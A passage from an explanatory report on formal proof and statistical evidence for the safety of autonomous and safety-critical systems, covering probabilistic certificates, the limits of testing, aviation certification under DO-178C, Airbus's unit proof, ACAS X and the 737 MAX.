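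Rowhammer and Spectre support Fetzer's argument. However, the argument applies equally to the calculations for a bridge, which engineers still do even though steel is physical. It also doesn't show how often hardware is to blame. Nor do the studies described here, since Fonseca and colleagues excluded hardware faults and Csmith was used to find compiler bugs.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out that a program acts on the world through a model of it. A proof can show that the program meets its specification, but the specification is written in terms of the same model, so the proof can't show that the model is right. His example was an American early-warning system that in 1960 reported a missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon. More recently, software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on false data from a faulty sensor and pushed the plane's nose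 down.

KRACK, the aircraft that left its area and the car on the wet road all fit Smith's description. A proof at least forces engineers to write their model down so that others can test it, but somebody then has to do the testing. Measuring the HACMS ground vehicle's stopping distance would probably have prevented its crashes, while further proofs about its software would not have.

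## Can a certificate state how likely harm is?

The certificates described so far rule out harm completely, but only if their assumptions hold and every disturbance has a hard limit. Gusts of wind have no known maximum, and a wheel may slip at any moment, so some sequence of events could push almost any machine into an unsafe state. Engineers can still try to prove that such a sequence is improbable.

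Take a robot that is ten steps from the edge of a loading platform. Each second it moves one step, away from the edge with probability 2/3 and towards it with probability 1/3. No barrier certificate exists, because ten steps in a row towards the edge would make the robot fall. But let d be its distance from the edge in steps, and consider the function

V = 2^(10 − d).

V is 1 at the start and 1,024 at the edge. A step towards the edge doubles V and a step away halves it, so the average factor is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. V may rise in any given second, but its expected value stays the same.

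V is a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state with these properties:

- It is never negative.
- Its expected value after the next step is never greater than its current value.
- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least some large number N in every unsafe state.

The chance that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most 1/N. For the robot, it is at most 1/1,024.

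Suppose V is frozen once the system first becomes unsafe. The expected value of V is at most 1 at the start and never rises, so it is still at most 1 at any later time. Let p be the probability that the system has become unsafe by then. With N = 1,000, the unsafe runs contribute at least 1,000p to the expected value, and the other runs can't offset this because V is never negative. So 1,000p is at most 1, which means p is at most 1 in 1,000. The same limit applies however long one waits, so it covers runs that never end. This is Ville's inequality. It also applies to a gambler who starts with €1, can't borrow and never gets a favourable bet. Whatever the gambler's strategy, the chance of ever having €1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000.

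### Proving probabilities close to 1

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use the loop of learner and verifier described earlier to train neural networks to serve as V. They want to prove that, with at least a given probability, a system reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. The proof requires the expected value of V to fall by some minimum amount at every step outside the goal.

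High probabilities are hard to prove in practice. To prove 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones. The verifier divides the state space into cells, checks one point in each, and relies on a limit on how steeply V can change to cover the rest of the cell. If V is steep, the cells have to be tiny. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their calculations, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide, which means thousands of times fewer cells for a system with two variables.

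They also calculate a tighter limit on a network's steepness. In a small example, the standard method gives a limit of 10, while theirs gives the exact value, 4.

The table shows the highest probability each version could prove in at least eight of ten attempts, with 30 minutes for each attempt.

| System | State variables | Without the two improvements | With both | Average time with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
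| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | less than 90% | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a method for systems that move continuously under random disturbances, and reports a practical limit of about five variables. With four variables, the method proved probabilities of up to 99.99% in 90 minutes, but it succeeded in only five of ten attempts. Now that such high probabilities can be proved, the main remaining obstacle is the number of variables.

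The learner in Badings and colleagues' method adjusts the controller along with V, so the certificate applies to the adjusted controller, not the engineer's original one. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion and the disturbance probabilities are correct.

### Monitoring a certificate by betting against it

If the real disturbances differ from the assumed ones, the expected value of V may rise. A monitor can't observe an expected value, and a single rise in V doesn't show that the certificate is wrong, because V often rises by chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this with imaginary bets. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and, before each observation, stakes part of it on V rising by more than the certificate allows. It raises an alarm if its capital reaches 20. While the certificate is valid for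 the real machine, none of these bets makes a profit on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the machine runs.

On the loading platform, the monitor could add 20% to its capital after each step towards the edge and subtract 10% after each step away. With the assumed probabilities, the average factor is 1/3 × 1.2 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 1. If the floor is slippery and the robot moves towards the edge with probability 2/5, the capital typically grows by about 1% per step and takes around 300 steps to reach 20. But if the robot takes ten steps in a row towards the edge, it falls when the capital is only 6.2, before the monitor raises an alarm.

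So the method limits false alarms but can miss real violations. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that a violation will probably trigger an alarm if it lasts long enough. In their formula, detecting a violation half as large takes four times as many observations.

In their experiments, when a building's heating lost 12% of its power, the best monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. With an 8% loss, it needed 3,043. This monitor gives more weight to earlier observations from similar states. The two monitors without this weighting never raised an alarm in either test. In another system, the controller's corrections were 5% too weak. This violated the certificate at every step, but each monitor detected it in fewer than half of the runs.

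Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 of Badings and colleagues' controllers and the certificates for them, after slowing the systems down and adding disturbances such as sensor errors. The best monitor raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs and the other two in about 11%. Some of the disturbed runs may never have violated the certificate, so these percentages aren't detection rates.

### Adding the chance of a false assumption

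On the slippery floor, the robot's chance of ever falling is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. This is about 18 times the bound of 1/1,024 proved for the model, although the probability of a step toward a fall has risen only from 1/3 to 2/5. At 1/2, the robot would be certain to fall eventually.

To say something about the real robot, one has to add the chance that the model is wrong. In every harmful run, the assumptions either held or failed, so

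total risk ≤ risk when the assumptions hold + chance that they fail.

If a proof gives 10⁻⁹ for the first term and the chance of a false assumption is 10⁻⁴, the total is at most 0.000100001. Improving the proof to 10⁻¹² would lower this total by less than a thousandth of one per cent. Halving the chance of a false assumption would almost halve it. With several assumptions, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances, whether or not the failures are independent. Giacobbe and colleagues use the same step to limit false alarms when several monitors run at once. All the probabilities must refer to the same period, such as one hour or one trip.

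The sum can be too pessimistic, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm. A car on a wet road may never need its full braking power. If only one false assumption in 100 led to harm, the total would be about 10⁻⁶, but engineers would need evidence for the one-in-100 figure.

"Chance" can also mean either how often something happens or how unsure engineers are about their model. If cars meet ice on one trip in 10,000, the proof doesn't cover those trips. If engineers are 99.99% sure that they have modelled the brakes correctly, the chance that the proof doesn't cover a given trip is also one in 10,000, but a mistake would affect every car on every trip. The gap in the Wi-Fi handshake's specification was a mistake of this kind, and nobody could have estimated its probability by counting how often the handshake had gone wrong.

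### How much testing can show

When failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). This is about 5% when λt = 3. So after t hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/t.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours of testing without a failure | Time with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 30 hours |
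| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | about 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (342,000 years) | 342 years |

If engineers change the software during the test, they have to start again unless they can show that the earlier hours still count. The tests also have to resemble real use, since a thousand cars could complete 30,000 hours over a dry weekend without providing any evidence about how they drive on ice.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods can't show that such software fails as rarely as it must. They reject two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly developers find and fix faults, but these too require excessive testing. The second is to run several programs that different teams wrote for the same task. If two programs each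 fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in 100 of the first program's failures comes from a situation that also defeats the second, the joint rate is a thousand times higher. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak.

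Littlewood and Strigini observe in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical targets. They recalled in 2011 that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

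Ashmore (2014) takes a more favourable view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the calculation above, because engineers can realistically test for 30,000 hours, though not for 3 billion.

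NASA's formal-methods researchers concluded that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods, because a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ can't be quantified. Proof is a sensible response, since it can exclude faults that tests would be unlikely to find, but it doesn't establish how likely harm is. Even if a proof rules out harm when its assumptions hold, the total probability engineers can claim is no lower than the figure they can justify for the assumptions failing. If that figure comes from tests, it will usually be closer to 10⁻⁴ than to 10⁻⁹.

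### Conformal prediction

A perception contract assumes a limit on a camera system's errors, and engineers have to support this assumption with data. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns measured errors into a limit for the next one. For example, if an engineer measures the error on 99 test images, the 95th smallest error serves as the limit, and the next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

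With the new error included, the list has 100 errors. If every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability at least 95%. This holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

The condition that every ordering is equally likely is called exchangeability. It fails if the 99 images come from clear days and the next one from fog. It can also fail for successive images from the same drive, because they resemble each other. An updated controller can break it too, by taking the car to places where the old controller never took it.

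Even when exchangeability holds, the 5% is an average over all conditions. If five-sixths of the images come from daylight and one-sixth from dusk, the limit could hold for 99% of daylight images and only 75% of dusk images. The 5% also applies to single images. If a camera takes ten images a second, the error would exceed the limit once every two seconds on average. To get a limit for whole drives, the engineer can record the largest error in each of many test drives and sort those instead.

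With n test drives, the smallest upper bound conformal prediction can prove on the chance that the next drive's error exceeds a limit is 1/(n + 1). After 9,999 drives, an engineer can set the limit at the largest error so far, and the next drive will exceed it with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴. If a certificate proves that the car is safe whenever its distance errors stay within this limit, the chance of harm per drive is at most 10⁻⁴ plus the chance that some other assumption fails. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion drives, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the limits of testing.

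### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

Supporters of formal proof have tried to build a complete safety argument for self-driving cars by combining proofs with failure rates. The argument starts with a verified operating-system kernel. A verified monitor, as in the Simplex design, then lets the driving software issue only commands that follow a set of formal rules. A theorem shows that a car following these rules doesn't cause collisions as long as its sensors are right. Engineers work out the sensors' failure rates with ordinary reliability methods, and those rates set an upper limit on how often the car causes a collision.

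These rules are usually Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For a stationary obstacle, the RSS minimum distance comes from the same formula that gave 42.8 metres in the braking example. If the car ahead is moving, the rule subtracts the distance that car needs to stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, so the minimum distance falls to 17.8 metres.

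Critics objected that the theorem doesn't show that such cars never collide. If the car ahead hits a fallen tree, it stops in much less than 25 metres, and the car behind may run into it while following every rule. Under RSS, the car behind isn't responsible for that collision. RSS also covers pedestrians, but only those who behave within stated limits. Supporters reply that no car can avoid every collision that others cause, and that rules for human drivers don't demand it either. This is a reasonable standard for judging a driver, but an estimate of how many people the car will injure would also have to include how often others break the rules.

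The two sides came closer to agreement on the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Under that name, engineers list every assumption and measure progress by how far they can shrink the list. They can then add up the chances of failure. If the kernel and monitor contribute 10⁻⁷ per hour, the brakes 10⁻⁶ and perception 10⁻⁴, the total is about 10⁻⁴, and further work on the kernel would be pointless until perception improves. (These figures are only an illustration.)

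However, the total is valid only if the list of assumptions is complete, because an assumption that nobody wrote down adds nothing to the total. For example, the argument for cars initially left out slippery roads and errors in reading the road layout.

The figure for perception is also much less reliable than the one for brakes. Engineers have measured how brakes wear out for decades, and one car's worn brakes don't affect another's, but if a network fails to recognise an unusual trailer, every car using that network will have the same problem. Past failure rates are a poor guide to how the network will handle new kinds of vehicles or road signs that someone has deliberately altered.

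Johnson and Butler's advice for aircraft in *Design for Validation* also applies to autonomous systems. They write that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if a model contains few interacting components and their failures affect each other in simple ways. A shuttle on a fenced track could meet these conditions, but a car in city traffic can't.

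## How does aviation use formal proof, and where does it resist it?

The target of one failure in a billion hours comes from the safety rules for airliners. Before an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves an aircraft, the manufacturer carries out a system safety assessment, in which its engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its worst consequence. A failure that could destroy the aircraft is classified as catastrophic. Its probability must be about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single fault may cause it.

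Failure records can support such figures for pumps and relays but not for software, so authorities look at how the developer built and checked the program. They usually refer to DO-178C, a standard the industry body RTCA issued in late 2011 to replace DO-178B. It sets objectives for each software level and leaves the choice of method largely to the developer.

| Worst consequence of failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
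|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | the separate effect of every condition |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | no structural requirement |
| None | none | E | 0 | no structural requirement |

The rates apply to the aircraft's functions. Nobody has shown that a program meeting all 71 objectives fails less often than once in a billion hours, and DO-178C doesn't claim that it does.

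Many of the objectives concern traceability. Suppose a function in a flight-control program keeps the elevator command between −10 and 10 degrees. A system requirement about structural loads leads to a high-level requirement for the software, then to a low-level requirement for this function, then to a few lines of C, and then to machine code. The developer has to show that each item satisfies the one above it, and that every line of code serves some requirement.

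Engineers write tests from the requirements, then use structural coverage to measure how much of the program those tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a program might raise the spoilers if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has armed them or the engines are in reverse. Four tests are enough for the eight combinations of these three conditions. In the first, the aircraft is on the ground, the spoilers are armed and the engines are not in reverse, so the spoilers rise. The second changes only "on the ground" and the third changes only "armed", and in both the spoilers stay down. The fourth is the same as the third but with the engines in reverse, so the spoilers rise. If the tests never reach some code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

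*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. It also cites projects that spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. The safety record is remarkable, but it doesn't cover programs that correctly implement a bad requirement.

### What a proof can replace

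DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out how a developer can use them instead of some reviews and tests, provided the method is sound.

Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, which already covers every execution. DO-333 therefore substitutes four other activities, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

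- **Cover:** the developer proves each requirement and justifies every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver.
- **Complete:** the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- **Dataflow:** each output depends only on the inputs that the design allows.
- **Extraneous:** people review the program for code that serves no requirement.

The limiter shows why completeness needs its own check. Its requirement might have three cases: inputs below −10 give −10, inputs above 10 give 10, and inputs in between stay as they are. These cases omit an input that is easy to overlook, the floating-point value "not a number", which results from dividing zero by zero, for instance. Every comparison with it is false, so none of the cases applies. A prover that checks whether the cases cover all inputs finds this gap, and the developer can add a fourth case or prove that the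 value never occurs.

But if the limit should be tighter at high speed and nobody wrote this down, the aircraft may break even though the four cases are complete. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't solve the general problem of missing requirements.

People also have to check that the formal statement matches the sentence it came from. The proof usually concerns source code while the aircraft runs machine code, so the developer has to show that compilation preserves the proved property. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described these conditions in 2010 in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, while they were helping to draft the supplement. They expected testing to remain mandatory and the primary way of verifying the executable program.

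The prover itself may need approval too. If a developer wants to skip a check because a tool has done it, the tool has to be qualified, which means collecting evidence that it works for this purpose. The demands are strictest for code generators and other tools that can put an error into the aircraft, and less strict for provers, which can only miss one. But qualification applies to a particular context, including the tool's options, the processor, the operating system and the libraries. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Airbus, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of contexts that engineers had to document and maintain. Airbus's process-management tool now detects a new context and runs the qualification tests automatically.

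If the prover wrote a proof log, as some SAT and SMT solvers do, the developer might only have to qualify a small checker, which would make it easier to replace or update the prover.

### Proof at Airbus

Airbus engineers began moving formal tools from research into production in 2001. From 2002 they used Caveat, a program prover for C, to replace unit tests on some of the A380's software. DO-333 didn't exist yet, and according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". Airbus later used the method on the A400M and the A350.

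Airbus calls the method unit proof. During detailed design, an engineer writes a contract for each C function. As in Hoare's notation, the precondition is what must be true when the function is called, and the postcondition is what must be true when it returns. Once the function is written, the prover tries to show that it meets the contract. The proof replaces the tests that use normal inputs and most of those that use abnormal ones.

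Other tools analyse properties that contracts don't cover. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes the ones Airbus was using or trying out in 2009. These tools are based on abstract interpretation, which follows sets of possible values through a program instead of single values. aiT calculates an upper limit on a task's running time, and StackAnalyzer calculates one on its stack memory. Astrée looks for run-time errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. It can analyse 500,000 lines of code, with almost no false alarms on the family of control programs for which its developers specialised it. Airbus had qualified aiT and StackAnalyzer by then, but not yet Astrée.

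In the newer process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, these tools also justify each other's assumptions. The unit prover assumes that calculations don't overflow and that certain pointers refer to separate memory, and Astrée checks both. The prover treats floating-point numbers as exact, and a tool called Fluctuat proves that the rounding errors are small enough to allow this. Engineers compile the program with CompCert, the verified compiler, so that properties of the C code carry over to the machine code. Each of these assumptions would otherwise need a review or a test.

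The main reason for the new process was cost. Verification took up about 70% of Airbus's software development costs, and the company aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. By 2018 it had not reached that goal. Brahmi and colleagues were "very confident" of a 50% gain on two medium-sized projects, but had no definite measurements.

The figures on how much code engineers could prove are better. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, report on all three of the new avionics products then in development:

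| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| C functions | 3,315 |
| C functions with a unit proof instead of unit tests | 98.5% |
| C functions for which someone wrote loop invariants | 336 (10%) |
| C functions for which someone completed a proof by hand | 75 (2.3%) |
| Assembly routines, all unit-tested | 230 |
| Developers | about 60 |
| Training before starting | 12 days each |

With the assembly routines included, proof replaced unit tests for about 92% of the units. Finding invariants was the main obstacle for Necula and Lee in 1996, but here nine in ten functions needed no invariant from a person, partly because engineers designed the functions to be small and simple. Airbus now requires the process for new avionics software that it develops in-house, and according to the presentation, projects kept to their schedules. The presentation includes no cost figures, and both accounts come from the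 company that built the process.

Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, has published a more specific estimate. Its engineers experimented with proving that a flight-control program handles abnormal inputs, using two Frama-C analysers on units averaging about 50,000 lines. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and a program prover dealt with the rest. Setup took about one person-month, as much as the manual analysis it replaced takes for every release, so the savings start with the second release. Moy and Ledinot present the proofs as an alternative to testing, but they explain that Dassault had previously relied on human analysis for these properties because tests were costly and inconclusive.

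Airbus's unit proofs concern individual functions. The high-level requirements remain informal, and engineers verify the assembled program with tests. The system safety assessment covers whether the program keeps the aircraft safe, and formal proof is much rarer there.

### Proving collision advice safe

ACAS X, which the FAA developed as the next generation of collision-avoidance systems, is one of the best-known attempts at a proof on that level. When another aircraft comes too close, the system tells the pilot to climb or descend, for example, or not to do so. It looks up this advice in large tables that an optimisation program has computed. The program weighs the danger of a collision against the cost of unnecessary alerts, averaged over many possible encounters. (The ACAS Xu neural networks replace a table of this kind.)

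In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a proof in KeYmaera about when such advice is safe. It treats two aircraft as colliding if they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in this form, where L is the condition for safe advice:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

In each cycle, the system either issues new advice that passes the test L or leaves the old advice in place. The pilot then adjusts the aircraft's vertical speed, and both aircraft move. The theorem is that no number of these cycles leads to a collision. L has two versions. The first requires the aircraft to stay far enough apart at every future moment. The second gives the boundary of the safe region directly, so a computer can quickly test whether a given state lies inside it.

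The boundary can be worked out by hand for a simple case. Two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, straight towards each other, closing at 1,000 feet per second. The system advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The model assumes the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared) or more.

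1. For 5 seconds nothing changes.
2. The aircraft takes 25/8 = 3.1 seconds to reach the advised climb rate and gains 39 feet.
3. It needs another 61 feet for a gap of 100 feet, which takes 61/25 = 2.4 seconds.

This adds up to 10.6 seconds. The aircraft must not be within 500 feet of each other before then, so the advice is safe if they are at least 11,100 feet apart when the system issues it.

Now suppose the aircraft is already descending at 25 feet per second. It loses 125 feet in the five seconds before the pilot reacts, takes 6.25 seconds to turn the descent into a climb, and then needs 9 seconds to get 100 feet above its starting altitude, more than 20 seconds in all. If the aircraft meet after 15 seconds, the climb will have brought this one back to about 31 feet from the other's altitude. The pilot would have been safer ignoring the advice and continuing to descend.

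Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advisory tables of a development version of ACAS X. In some states, the tables' advice was outside the safe region. Their proof therefore gave the developers they were working with a list of states to investigate, but it didn't show that ACAS X was safe.

Such a conflict isn't necessarily a design error. The region covers the slowest response the model allows, and many pilots will react faster. The system may also correct the problem by telling the pilot to climb harder or to turn the climb into a descent. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second kind of region, from which a later advisory can still prevent the collision. But minimising the average penalty can also produce a system that allows a rare collision to reduce alerts, and someone should decide explicitly whether to permit this.

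The proofs also assumed that the other aircraft keeps flying straight, although its pilot may be reacting too. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions.

### What code proof would have missed on the 737 MAX

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor overstated the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The investigations didn't trace either crash to MCAS code that failed to meet its requirements.

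In simplified form, the requirement was to lower the nose when the measured angle of attack was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Engineers could have proved that every execution of the program met this requirement. The program would still have lowered the nose on both flights, because that was the correct behavior under the requirement.

The errors were in the safety assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The rules allow a major failure once in 100,000 hours, and they allow a single fault to cause it. This is why MCAS could rely on one sensor even though the aircraft had two. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, that design would have been unacceptable however good the code was.

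The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement within seconds, counter it with their trim switches and, if necessary, cut the power to the motor. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would correct each in turn. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the simulator tests behind this assumption because Boeing had simulated the nose-down movement without the other effects of a failed sensor, which include a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. On the first of the two flights, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

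A formal model of the whole aircraft would have needed an assumption about how quickly the pilots would react, as the ACAS X theorem does. That might have led someone to test the assumption properly, but it could equally have led to a valid proof that assumed the same reaction time of a few seconds. A model that let the sensor report any value would have been more useful, because the proof would have failed and produced a faulty reading as the counterexample. But engineers who had rated the failure as major had little reason to build such a model.

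Proof might have caught a different fault. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, but the display software gave this warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the software didn't meet the requirement. A proof against a formal high-level requirement can reveal this kind of mismatch, though so can an ordinary test.

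Boeing changed the requirements for MCAS before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and is limited so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### The rules for machine learning in late 2026

Machine learning causes trouble for DO-178C at almost every step. Requirements don't specify what each weight in a neural network should do, so nobody can trace the weights back to them. Structural coverage doesn't help either. A network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

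EASA wants to establish general rules before it approves many applications. EASA (2026) lists two recent drafts. NPA 2025-07, from November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The proposed third issue of EASA's guidance paper on AI followed in June 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

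EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which requires developers to document how they chose and checked their data, how they trained the model, and how well it performs on independent data. EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. It is exploring formal analysis of neural networks and runtime monitors as ways to meet its objectives, but requires neither. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only systems in which no machine-learning component is at level A or B, and only models that learn from labelled data before they go into service.

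The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, such as starting with less critical functions and approving only models that stop learning before they enter service. The agency settles the details case by case in "issue papers". Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this route for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because a mistake would have only minor consequences, which puts the function at level D. It agreed with the FAA on the evidence needed about the network's design, training data and performance. The network had to meet the same standard as conventional software at that level.

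The two authorities hope to agree on a common standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EASA doesn't mention the standard in its September 2026 overview. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave June 2027 as the planned date for the supporting document. The committee has limited the first edition to levels C and D because its members couldn't agree on guidance for A and B.

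Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA also has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates on how developers produce a model and contains too little about the model itself. The FAA wants evidence of properties such as the model's expected error, confidence and sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). Of these, neural-network verifiers are designed to prove only sensitivity. They could do so over the whole permitted input range for a small network with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. Expected error depends on how often each input occurs in service, so estimating it requires data.

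Under ASTM F3269, a manufacturer can avoid proving much about the network. ASTM International first published this industry standard in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021. It covers designs like Simplex, in which the manufacturer develops the monitor, the switch and the fallback with rigour that matches the hazard. These components are ordinary software, so DO-178C and DO-333 apply to them without changes.

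The standard doesn't require an authority to accept less evidence about the network. EASA's position is that being part of a larger system does not by itself lower a machine-learning component's assurance level. The manufacturer has to show in the safety assessment that the monitor contains every failure that matters. A monitor for MCAS, for example, would not have caught the failure if it had read the same faulty angle-of-attack sensor, because it would also have registered the nose as too high.

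### Why proof is still the exception

In *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods* (2020), Thierry Lecomte, who develops formal tools for industry, wrote that industrial uses of formal methods were still exceptions. He listed explanations he often heard: people don't understand the methods, employees lack the training, the tools don't fit existing development processes, and customers don't ask for them. In a survey the same year by Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol, most of the 130 experts also blamed engineers' lack of training. Both sources cover industry in general. The experts work on formal methods themselves, so they may underestimate how often a manager considers formal methods and decides, for good reasons, that they aren't worth the money.

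Airbus's experience suggests that training is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Each developer needs only twelve days, although the company also provides specialists who help when a proof fails. Writing formal designs proved harder than learning the tools. Some developers wrote the code before the contract, which defeats much of the contract's purpose, and some designs took more effort than expected because their requirements were informal. Brahmi and colleagues likewise write that informal designs and incompatible tools had limited the savings from Airbus's earlier proofs. To benefit from a prover, a company also has to change how it develops software.

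Approval is also less predictable than with tests. DO-333 gives formal proof a recognised route, but NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* mentions that developers and authorities were expected to need further guidance, so NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. A developer who has passed many DO-178 audits with tests knows what the auditor will ask and can repeat what worked before, whereas a first project with proofs has to qualify new tools and justify the four alternative activities.

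Formal methods may be more common than people think. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* argues that successes often go unrecognised, partly because the technology is renamed, for example as "model-based". One long-running example outside Airbus is the C-130J transport aircraft. Military Embedded Systems reports that Lockheed Martin used SPARK, a toolset for proofs about Ada programs, on the aircraft in 1997, and that BAE Systems has since used it to maintain the software.

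The best argument against wider use of formal proof is that existing practice works. If faulty implementation of requirements hasn't killed anyone, proving that the code implements them can't save many lives. Moy and Ledinot themselves say that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements. This helps explain why Airbus justified unit proof mainly on cost, and why its strongest results concern code that engineers would otherwise have to retest after every change.

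That argument is weaker for new kinds of software. The record since 1992 comes from programs that people specified line by line and could test thoroughly, and Airbus says that programs have outgrown what this approach can handle at a reasonable cost. Flight-control functions that learn from data have no comparable record and, at levels A and B, no agreed standard.

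## What do rail, road, nuclear and medical regulators accept?

Outside aviation, formal proof is routine mainly in railway signalling. Nuclear regulators have used it to settle doubts about particular programs. The rules for cars and medical devices rely almost entirely on other evidence.

| Product | Who decides before use | Main evidence | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train control software (Europe) | Safety authority, after an independent assessment | Approved combinations of techniques, tests, safety case | Highly recommended at the two strictest levels |
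| Reactor shutdown software (Canada, UK) | Nuclear regulator | Inspection, tests, safety case | Case by case |
| Cars (US) | The manufacturer | Tests against federal standards | Not required |
| Automated cars (EU, UK) | Approval authority | Tests, audits, safety case | Not required |
| Higher-risk medical software (US) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Performance tests, risk analysis, process documents | Not required |

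### The B method and Paris Metro line 14

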